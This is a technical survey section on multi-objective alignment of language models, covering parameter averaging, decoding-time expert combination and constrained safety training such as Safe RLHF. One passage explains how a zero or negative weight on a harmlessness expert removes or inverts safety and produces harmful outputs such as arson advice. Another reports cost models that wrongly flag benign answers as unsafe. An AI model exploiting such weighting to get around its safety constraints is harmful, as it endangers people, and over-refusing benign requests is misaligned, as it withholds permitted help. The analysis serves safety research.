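Averaging produces one model that runs as fast as any single expert. With two LLaMA-7B experts for summarization, one rewarded for completeness and one for factual accuracy, averaging gave trade-offs very close to those of models retrained at each setting. The retrained models did slightly better on news articles, while the averaged models did slightly better on Reddit posts.

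Averaging two experts' parameters gives roughly the average of their outputs, even though a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. This is because fine-tuning moves a pretrained model only a short way, and any smooth function is roughly linear over a short enough distance. Rame and colleagues prove that the averaged model is near-optimal in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, but they call the general claim a working hypothesis.

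Averaging weights fails for networks trained from scratch. A network's hidden units can swap places without changing its output, so two networks may do the same computation in different places. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in language models. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys, so flipping the signs of both the query and key matrices leaves its output unchanged. But averaging the layer with its flipped copy makes both matrices zero. For example, 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) both equal 6, but averaging the factors gives 0 × 0.

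A shared starting point is not enough to guarantee a good compromise either. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

$r_1$ is highest at (1, 1) and $r_2$ at (3, −1). Averaging these points equally gives (2, 0), where the equally weighted reward is −3.5. The true optimum is (2, −0.6), with a reward of −2.6. It is closer to the peak of $r_2$ than the average is because $r_2$ falls off four times as steeply in $y$ as $r_1$.

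Bone Soup trains each expert on a mixture of rewards, with a share $b$ on the expert's main objective and the rest split equally among the others. With $b=0.6$, the two experts in the example have an average of about (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal.

The user's weights then need converting, because the experts are no longer pure. For two objectives, the coefficient on the first expert is

$$m_1=\frac{w_1-(1-b)}{2b-1},\qquad m_2=1-m_1$$

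With $b=0.8$, a user who asks for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gets the first expert unchanged. A user who puts all the weight on the first objective gets 4/3 of the first expert minus 1/3 of the second, which extrapolates beyond the two experts. The method tries $b$ at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the training steps and keeps the best value.

Neither version can always reach the best policy. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, sometimes no average of the single-objective experts is optimal. Even when an optimal average exists, its coefficients may differ from the user's preference weights.

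### Multiplying next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues combine the experts' predictions instead, in a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). It follows from the KL-penalized optimum. An expert trained to that optimum on $r_i$ alone is $\pi_i=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)/Z_i$. Raising each expert to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)\prod_i Z_i(x)^{-w_i}$$

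The weights sum to one, so the exponent on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 1. The last product does not depend on the response, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels it and gives exactly $\pi_w$, the policy that training on the weighted sum would have produced. The experts must share a reference model and $\beta$. If one expert had half the $\beta$ of the others, its objective would count double.

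Nobody can list every possible response, so MOD applies the rule to one token at a time:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

Suppose the answer to the warfarin question so far reads "Ibuprofen can", and the next word will be "potentiate", "increase" or "worsen". One expert was trained to give detail and the other to use plain language.

| Next word | Detail expert | Plainness expert | Combined, equal weights | Combined, 0.8 on detail |
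|---|---|---|---|---|
| potentiate | 70% | 2% | 23% | 52% |
| increase | 28% | 28% | 54% | 42% |
| worsen | 2% | 70% | 23% | 6% |

At equal weights, the combined value for "potentiate" is $\sqrt{0.70\times0.02}=0.118$ before rescaling. The value for "increase" is higher, at 0.28, because both experts give it a moderate probability. A coin-flip between the experts would have chosen "increase" only 28% of the time. Shi and colleagues' version always takes the most probable word, so it would write "increase" at equal weights and "potentiate" when the expert that gives that word 0.70 has a weight of 0.8.

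Combining experts token by token only approximates combining them over whole responses, because it rescales the probabilities at every step without accounting for later tokens. Suppose two experts each give openings A and B a 50% chance. After A, they agree on how to continue. After B, there are two possible continuations, to which one expert gives 90% and 10% and the other gives 10% and 90%. At equal weights, the exact rule for whole responses gives A a probability of 62.5%, because the experts' later disagreement lowers the probability of B. The token-level rule gives A and B 50% each, so it puts too much probability on openings that the experts would continue differently. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce quality. Their guarantee bounds the loss from imperfect experts, but it applies to the product over whole responses.

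In experiments with LLaMA-2-7B, multi-objective decoding (MOD) beat parameter averaging on every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. MOD did worse than retrained models when balancing harmlessness and humour.

MOD can also combine models of different sizes, provided they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and produced less toxic text. At roughly equal weights, though, the coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

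### Steering a frozen model

Training a full expert for each objective is expensive when the main model is large. GenARM keeps the main model frozen and trains a small reward model for each objective. An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, which is little help in choosing the next word. GenARM uses an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards for individual tokens. It learns from comparisons, and the next token then follows

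$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i \pi_{\theta_i}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is the reward model for objective $i$. This needs one extra model per objective at every token. PARM replaces them with a single reward model, which has some shared parameters and a small separate set for each objective. The user's weights mix the separate sets.

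Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's shared and separate parts interfere with each other. Their reward model, UniARM, computes one set of features $h$ for all objectives. It turns a written description of each objective into a vector, averages the vectors using the user's weights, and derives a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ from the average:

$$\tilde h=(1+\gamma)\odot h+\eta$$

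The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Changing the weights therefore adjusts the same features instead of switching between different ones.

In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness that used Alpaca-7B as both the frozen model and the basis for the reward models, UniARM's hypervolume was 18.5% higher than PARM's and its mean inner product was 30.2% higher. When the same 7-billion-parameter reward models steered a frozen model with 65 billion parameters, the gains shrank to 9.1% and 6.8%. Part of the improvement comes from an extra training loss on overall preferences. Without it, the 18.5% hypervolume gain would have been 13.4%.

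*UniARM* also includes examples of how PARM responds to small changes in the preference weights. For a question based on a sexist stereotype, raising the weight on harmlessness from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered PARM's harmlessness score from 12.3 to −7.7. The score rose to 8.8 at a weight of 0.6. Cutting the weight on helpfulness from 1.0 to 0.9 made PARM's answer more helpful and more harmful. UniARM was steadier but also made mistakes. Its helpfulness score rose from −0.4 to 2.7 as the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.6 to 0.4. These are single answers to a question picked as an illustration, so they are weak evidence of how often either method fails.

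A value function provides a different kind of guidance. It takes a partial response and predicts the final reward if the reference model were to write the rest. To train one, a developer generates complete responses, scores them, and fits the model to predict the final score from each partial version. With one value function $V_i$ per objective, the rule for the next piece of text $z$ is

$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i V_i(x,y_{<t},z)\Big)$$

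MAVIS (Multi-Objective Alignment via Value-Guided Inference-Time Search) works this way, with a small value model for each objective and weights set by the user. The forecast can take later text into account, which helps with the problem of openings A and B. It is still imperfect, because the steered model writes the rest of the response and may not write what the reference model would have written.

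### Protecting the worst-off objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use value functions without asking anyone for weights. Their method, RMOD, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_w\;\sum_i w_i V_i(x,y_{<t};\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In practice, it builds the response in blocks of, say, 16 tokens. For each block:

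1. The reference model writes 16 candidates.
2. The value functions score every candidate on every objective.
3. A short calculation finds the worst-case weights for this set of candidates.
4. RMOD keeps the candidate with the highest total under those weights.

Suppose one candidate scores 4 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, and another scores 2 and −0.5. Equal weights give totals of 1 and 0.75, so the first wins. Harmlessness is the lower score for both candidates, so with a weak KL penalty the worst-case weighting is almost entirely on harmlessness, and the second candidate wins. A stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to equal.

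The example also shows a weakness of comparing scores across objectives. The method will mostly protect the objective whose reward model gives the lowest numbers, even if they are lower only because that model uses a different scale. Raising the lowest score also does not guarantee that it reaches any particular level. Such a guarantee would require a limit on cost during decoding.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using GPT-4o to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They compared the lower of each response's two scores with the lower of the reference model's two scores. RMOD won on 59.1% of prompts, and the same kind of decoding with equal weights won on 57.6%. With about 1,000 prompts, a gap this small could easily be chance. The gap was larger when reward models scored the responses. RMOD also outperformed equal weights with up to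 ten objectives, although both methods got worse as objectives were added.

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, bring the user's weights back into this approach and remove the need for trained reward models. Their method, also called MATO, describes each objective in a sentence, such as "use concise language". It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without that sentence in the prompt, and uses the log-ratio as a reward. As the response grows, MATO adds up the rewards $\hat R_i$ and moves weight toward objectives that have fallen behind:

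$$w_i^*\;\propto\;w_i\,e^{-\hat R_i/\tau_w}$$

The temperature $\tau_w$ controls how far the weights can move from the user's choice. With equal starting weights, rewards of 2 and 1, and $\tau_w=1$, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. MATO multiplies the prompted distributions together using these weights and then amplifies the difference from the unprompted model.

On questions that each came with four preferences, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.30 out of 5 with MATO and 4.19 when the preferences were listed in the prompt. The score for the lowest-scoring preference rose from 3.23 to 3.42. The gains are modest for a method that takes considerably more computation. MATO has a clearer advantage in control. When Luo and colleagues varied the balance between helpfulness and humour, ordinary prompting earned high rewards but covered the Pareto front unevenly, and MATO covered it much better.

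### What each approach costs

For $N$ objectives, the requirements are roughly as follows.

| Method | What to store | What to run for each token | Adding an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | $N$ experts | One averaged model | Train one expert |
| Bone Soup | $N$ experts | One averaged model | Retrain every expert on a new mixture |
| MOD | $N$ experts | $N$ experts | Train one expert |
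| GenARM | Main model and $N$ reward models | All of them | Train one reward model |
| PARM, UniARM | Main model and one reward model | Both | Retrain the reward model |
| RMOD | Main model and $N$ value functions | 16 candidates, with value checks after each block | Train one value function |
| MATO | Main model | Main model with $N+2$ prompts | Write a sentence |

The first three methods need little storage if the experts are small adapters on one shared model. Averaging is also the fastest for a single user, but, as with CLP, each new setting needs its own merged parameters. MOD can use the same loaded experts to serve people with different preference weights.

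Luo and colleagues report generation times of 0.05 seconds per token for Rewards-in-Context, which runs one model, 0.12 for MOD and 0.16 for MATO. Training took 3.4 hours for Rewards-in-Context and 131 for MOD, while MATO needed none. With three objectives, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the reference model. Decoding with fixed weights took 3.14 seconds, so almost all of RMOD's time goes to generating and scoring the candidates. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on RMOD's answers, which kept most of the benefit at the original speed but fixed the balance between objectives.

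Quality is harder to compare because the hypervolume ranking in *Bone Soups* changed with the task. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup scored 1.24, ahead of MOD at 1.08, Rewarded Soups at 1.06 and Rewards-in-Context at 0.45. On summarization, Rewards-in-Context led Bone Soup by 1.23 to 1.12, but only 6 of the 11 Rewards-in-Context settings were on the Pareto front.

Two 2026 studies of token-level guidance disagree even though they used the same dataset and frozen model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAGE, which treats each objective as a party that offers the model incentives and computes an equilibrium among them at every token.

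| Method | Hypervolume in the UniARM study | Hypervolume in the CAGE study |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | – | 261.3 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | – |
| PARM | 109.0 | 102.6 |
| GenARM | 97.7 | 110.7 |
| MOD | 88.7 | 114.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 68.5 | – |

The two columns rank PARM, GenARM and MOD in opposite orders. The studies tested different ranges of weights, which affects hypervolume. Chen and colleagues also describe MOD as combining models in parameter space, which is what Rewarded Soups does, so their MOD result may be for a different method. CAGE's large lead nearly disappeared in a test with three objectives, where it scored 7.26 and GenARM scored 7.17. Each study supports its own method over the others it tested, but together they do not establish a ranking of the older methods.

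### The expert that nobody constrained

Rewarded Soups and MOD postpone the choice of trade-off until after training by storing a separate expert for each objective. One of these experts is trained for helpfulness alone, with no limit on harm. Setting the weight on harmlessness to zero runs that expert unchanged, and anyone who obtains the files can do this regardless of the settings the official interface allows.

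An operator can set a minimum weight for harmlessness, but a small weight gives little protection because the harmlessness expert can't block a word on its own. Suppose the helpfulness expert gives a dangerous next word a probability of 90%, the harmlessness expert gives it 0.1%, and the only alternative is a safe word. Under MOD, with weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the dangerous word still has a 78% probability. At equal weights, this falls to 9%.

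Bone Soup includes harmlessness in every expert's training mixture, but this doesn't protect against a user putting all the weight on helpfulness. In that case, the conversion formula subtracts part of the harmlessness expert to cancel harmlessness's share. MATO's correction doesn't help at this extreme either, because a weight that starts at zero stays at zero.

Freezing the main model removes the need for a full helpfulness expert, but a reward model can still steer the main model toward harm. One test question in *UniARM* is how to vandalize a classroom. With all the weight on helpfulness, UniARM's answer included advice on not getting caught and scored −44.3 for harmlessness, compared with −34.5 for PARM's.

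A harmlessness expert can be misused to produce harmful text by giving it a negative weight. Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert with weights that summed to one but could be negative. The helpfulness expert alone scored −8.3 for harmlessness. The score fell to −12.0 with weights of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and to −14.9 with weights of 5 and −4, where the model recommended an accelerant to a user who wanted to burn down their parents' house. Neither expert had been trained to be harmful, but the negative weight favored the words that the harmlessness expert had learned to avoid.

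## Training a model under an explicit safety limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made harmlessness a constraint instead of a term in the weighted sum. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall judgment.

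The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. If labellers judged response $y_h$ more harmful than $y_s$, the loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_h)-c(y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_h\,c(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_s\,c(y_s)\big)$$

where the label $l$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Rankings alone could not fix this zero point.

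### A price on harm

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to cost at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses, so they limited the average instead, requiring $\mathbb{E}[c]\le\tau$. To solve this problem they used a Lagrangian, which charges the policy a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the budget:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

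If a policy exceeds the budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers its total without limit, so only policies within the budget can be optimal.

In practice, training alternates between the two variables. The policy takes a PPO step toward higher $r-\lambda c$, and then $\lambda$ responds to the recent average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, uses the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

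with step size $\alpha$. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, and the logarithm keeps it positive.

For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy has a familiar form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is again a weighted sum, so a large enough reward can still outweigh a response's cost. But here the constraint determines the weight on cost, which increases when the average cost exceeds the limit.

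Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. After the first round, they added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than the original in helpfulness and 238 points higher in harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

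Some of this improvement must come from the new prompts and labels. A better test of adjusting the safety penalty's weight during training is a comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high weights sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness, and very low weights did the reverse. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

### Why the price can overshoot

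*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the weakness of alternating updates with a model that has only two possible answers. The first has reward 1 and cost 0.7, the second has reward 0 and cost −0.3, and the budget is 0. The model stays within the budget if it gives the first answer at most 30% of the time. The reference model gives it 30% of the time, and $\beta=0.05$.

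The solution is $\lambda=1$, where the first answer's extra cost cancels its extra reward and the policy still gives that answer 30% of the time. A small error in $\lambda$ has a large effect. At $\lambda=0.9$ the best policy gives the first answer 76% of the time, and at $\lambda=1.1$ only 5%.

Suppose training finds the best policy for the current penalty weight, then changes the weight by 0.6 times the amount by which the policy's rate of unsafe responses exceeds the 30% limit. If the weight starts slightly off, the corrections overshoot by growing amounts until the weight alternates between about 0.95 and 1.09, and the unsafe rate between 54% and 6%. The two policies average 30%, but a developer releases only one model, which will be either far over the limit or needlessly cautious. With a multiplier below about 0.48, the swings would die out.

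Li, Ju and Shroff used the same step size but moved the policy by one gradient step at a time, and standard training still oscillated without settling. Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next change. In their language model experiment, the update to $\lambda$ replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If the excess cost has just fallen from 0.4 to 0.3, the update uses 0.2 and raises $\lambda$ less.

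They prove that the final policy and Lagrange multipliers converge to the solution, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. The proof requires bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every response some minimum probability, and the existence of a policy that meets every constraint by some margin. It also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. For a neural network, they prove only that training gets within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on the errors in each policy update.

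On Alpaca-7B, optimistic training met the safety constraint, while standard training ended with worse safety scores. Li, Ju and Shroff chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training becomes unstable.

### Finding the price before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the alternation by calculating $\lambda$ first. Substituting the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ back into the Lagrangian removes the policy from the problem. What remains is the dual function:

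$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-\tau)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

The inner average is over the reference model's responses, so a developer can estimate $D$ without training anything. $D$ is convex with slope $\tau-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$, so it is lowest where the average cost equals the budget, or at $\lambda=0$ if the policy already stays within the budget there. In the two-answer example, $D$ is 0.324 at $\lambda=0.9$, 0.300 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.315 at $\lambda=1.1$, so the minimum is at the correct value, $\lambda=1$.

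The method has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. Find the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D$ on the stored scores.
3. Train the model once on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$.

The stored scores can be reused for a different budget or $\beta$, and the same kind of calibration can set a penalty weight for decoding.

The model-based version, MoCAN, uses existing reward and cost models. In the final step, it samples a winner for each pair of responses from the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r-\lambda c$, then trains on the labeled pairs with DPO. The preference-based version, PECAN, instead first trains one model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons, both with DPO, and uses their log-ratios $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the helpfulness and safety scores.

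As in DPO, these log-ratios omit a constant that differs by prompt, so an absolute safety budget would be meaningless. Huang, Li and colleagues instead require the new model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin, because the constant cancels in this comparison.

The experiments used Alpaca-7B, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For eight safety margins, the improvement predicted from the stored scores was close to what the trained models achieved. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable $\lambda$. The number of responses per prompt mattered more, because with fewer than about 100, the estimate of $\lambda$ was too high, especially for strict limits. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, MoCAN was safer than DPO and Safe RLHF at any given level of helpfulness. PECAN did slightly worse, mainly because its log-ratios were imperfect measures of helpfulness and safety.

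Li, Ju and Shroff object that the calculated $\lambda$ is correct for an ideal policy, which a network may be unable to reach. The accurate predictions suggest that the gap between the ideal policy and the trained one can be small, at least for one constraint on one 7-billion-parameter model. A more basic limitation is that $\lambda$ is calculated for one reward function, so changing the preference weights changes its correct value.

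### Constraints on fixed preference data

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the alternating updates but trains the policy with DPO. Huang, Li and colleagues point out that this requires training a new model for every value of $\lambda$. They add that the method's update does not prevent $\lambda$ from falling below zero, which would reward harm.

SACPO, a method by Wachi and colleagues, splits the problem into stages. The best policy factorizes as

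$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(r/\beta)}_{\text{best for helpfulness}}\;\times\;\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$$

A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference model in a second run on safety data, with KL strength $\beta/\lambda$. Both stages can use DPO on stored comparisons. The developer must still choose $\lambda$, and Huang, Li and colleagues write that SACPO sets it conservatively, so the result may not solve the original problem.

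In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared SACPO, an offline method, with their own online method, CS-RLHF, on 1,172 prompts that included jailbreaks. Human judges found CS-RLHF's answer less harmful in 554 cases and SACPO's in 509, a difference that could be due to chance. They found CS-RLHF's answer more helpful in 695 cases and SACPO's in 461. A variant of SACPO, P-SACPO, tied with CS-RLHF on harmlessness in 948 cases.

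SafeDPO also works by direct alignment. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it solves the safety-constrained problem with supervised learning instead of the reinforcement learning used in Safe RLHF.

### What the limit promises

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and its responses have a cost of −1 on 90 of them and +5 on the other 10. The average cost is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of the responses are unsafe. Whether this model is acceptable depends on the kind of limit.

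| Requirement | Result in the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.4 | Yes |
| Average cost at most 0, with 90% confidence | upper bound of −0.17 | Yes |
| Average cost of the worst tenth at most 0 | 5 | No |
| Cost of every response at most 0 | highest cost of 5 | No |

Safe RLHF aims for the first of these but measures the average on a limited sample, so the true average could be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this uncertainty with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts before training. The rest are used to train a candidate under a deliberately strict limit, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below $\tau$. The candidate then answers the $m$ reserved prompts, and the method computes an upper bound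 on its average cost:

$$\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost on those prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above $\tau$, the method returns no model. In the example, $s$ is 1.81 and $t$ is 1.29 for 90% confidence, so the bound is $-0.4+0.23=-0.17$ and the model passes. A larger test with the same proportions would only lower the bound further, even though the model is unsafe a tenth of the time.

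The guarantee assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The guarantee would also weaken if a developer kept training new candidates and testing them on the same reserved prompts until one passed.

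In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would have about a 4% chance of producing no failures, so the result supports the promised rate, but 30 trials are too few to show a much lower one. In a second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model and a single run per method at each budget, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

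### Controlling the worst responses

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Sort a model's responses from least to most costly, and let $Q(q)$ be the cost at fraction $q$ of the way through the list. Their method, RAD, compares the trained model with the reference model at each point and requires

$$\int_0^1 u(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

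where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and $u(q)$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights treat all responses alike. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the average of the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The formula counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, and the trained model has the distribution in the example. With equal weights, the 90 lower-cost responses contribute an improvement of 0.9, so the model satisfies the constraint with $\kappa=0.9$ even though the cost of the worst tenth has risen from 0 to 5. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the improvement is 0, and the model fails the constraint for any positive $\kappa$.

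The theorem guarantees a fall of $\kappa$ in the weighted risk only if the trained model is no worse than the reference model anywhere in the distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues write that any deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint does not enforce this.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with several weightings. The cost model classified 97% of responses from the CVaR version as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for RAD with equal weights. The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its reward-model score for helpfulness was lower.

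Another test used HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts that played no part in training, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons, more harmful in 25%, and tied in the rest. A version that weights high costs more smoothly was less harmful in 28% and more harmful in 20%. These results are encouraging but modest evidence of better tail control on unfamiliar prompts.

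None of these methods guarantees that every response will be safe. Pandit and colleagues explain that they didn't attempt this because the worst case over all possible responses would dominate training and make it brittle.

### When the cost model is wrong

Every guarantee described so far applies to a cost model's score, which may differ from the harm a response does. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost models for the three rounds correctly ranked 74% to 76% of pairs and correctly classified 85% to 96% of responses as safe or unsafe.

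Huang, Li and colleagues prove that if the cost model has a small error, the true safety level falls short of the target by at most an amount proportional to that error. But they measure the error on responses from the reference model, and training can make rare responses that the cost model misjudges common. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the cost model scores it the same as the harmless ones. If the harmful answer's reward is 1 point higher and $\beta=0.25$, the best policy gives it 36% of the time. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it penalizes the harmful and harmless answers equally.

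The zero point can also be wrong. In HC-RLHF, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, without the two terms for safety labels. This training doesn't tie a cost of zero to a human judgement that a response is safe, so a statistically valid certificate that the average cost is below zero gives little information about how much harm remains.

Pandit and colleagues criticize Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting to words instead of meaning. In one example, a user writing a book asked how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response said this wasn't possible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model gave this response a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" scored 0.70.

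They also argue that the rankings can outweigh the safety labels. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so a safe response could score above zero just because it is slightly worse than another safe one. This argument applies to a loss that uses each label once, but the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels for every pair, so each of the five labels counts four times. If each response could have its own score and the rankings were consistent, minimizing the published loss would leave every safe response below zero.

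Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompt-response pairs that people labelled as safe or unsafe. To compare it with Safe RLHF's cost model, they collected Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. The new classifier marked 786 as safe, and experts agreed on 714 of these. The old cost model marked only 94 as safe, and experts agreed on 86. The old model therefore marked as unsafe at least 628 responses that experts considered safe.

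The two classifiers were about equal on the more dangerous error, passing a harmful response. Experts judged 9.2% of the responses the new classifier passed to be unsafe, and 8.5% of those the old model passed. The new classifier's advantage is that it raises far fewer false alarms.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues also replace the moving price with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the budget:

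$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

In the two-answer example, the one-sided penalty is easier to set than an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. The ordinary penalty keeps the first answer at 30% only if its weight is exactly 1, and at 1.1 the share drops to 5%. With the one-sided penalty, any $\lambda$ above 1 gives exactly 30%, because the policy gains nothing from reducing the cost further once it is within the budget.

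A large enough penalty also limits how far the best policy can go over budget. Without the KL term, which their theorem omits, the policy that maximizes this objective must score at least as well as the best policy within the budget, so its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains by breaking the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, that gain is at most $R_{\max}$, so $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the excess cost at or below $\epsilon$. The theorem gives the same value for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, but the gain can then reach $2R_{\max}$, so the required $\lambda$ is twice as large.

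The theorem holds for the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment, without calculating $R_{\max}$. The theorem also concerns average learned cost, so "certifiable" in the method's name doesn't mean that the method certifies individual responses.

On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. The judge was CS-RLHF's own cost model, which favours a policy trained to satisfy it. Human judges saw a smaller difference on the 1,172 prompts, preferring CS-RLHF for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. The two methods differ in both cost model and penalty, so these comparisons don't show how much the fixed penalty contributes.

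## Enforcing a safety limit while text is generated

Training methods such as Safe RLHF build a safety limit into the model's parameters, so a hospital that wants a stricter limit than the developer chose needs a new training run. The alternative is to leave the parameters unchanged and apply the limit to the text as the model writes it, or just afterwards.

### Choosing among finished answers

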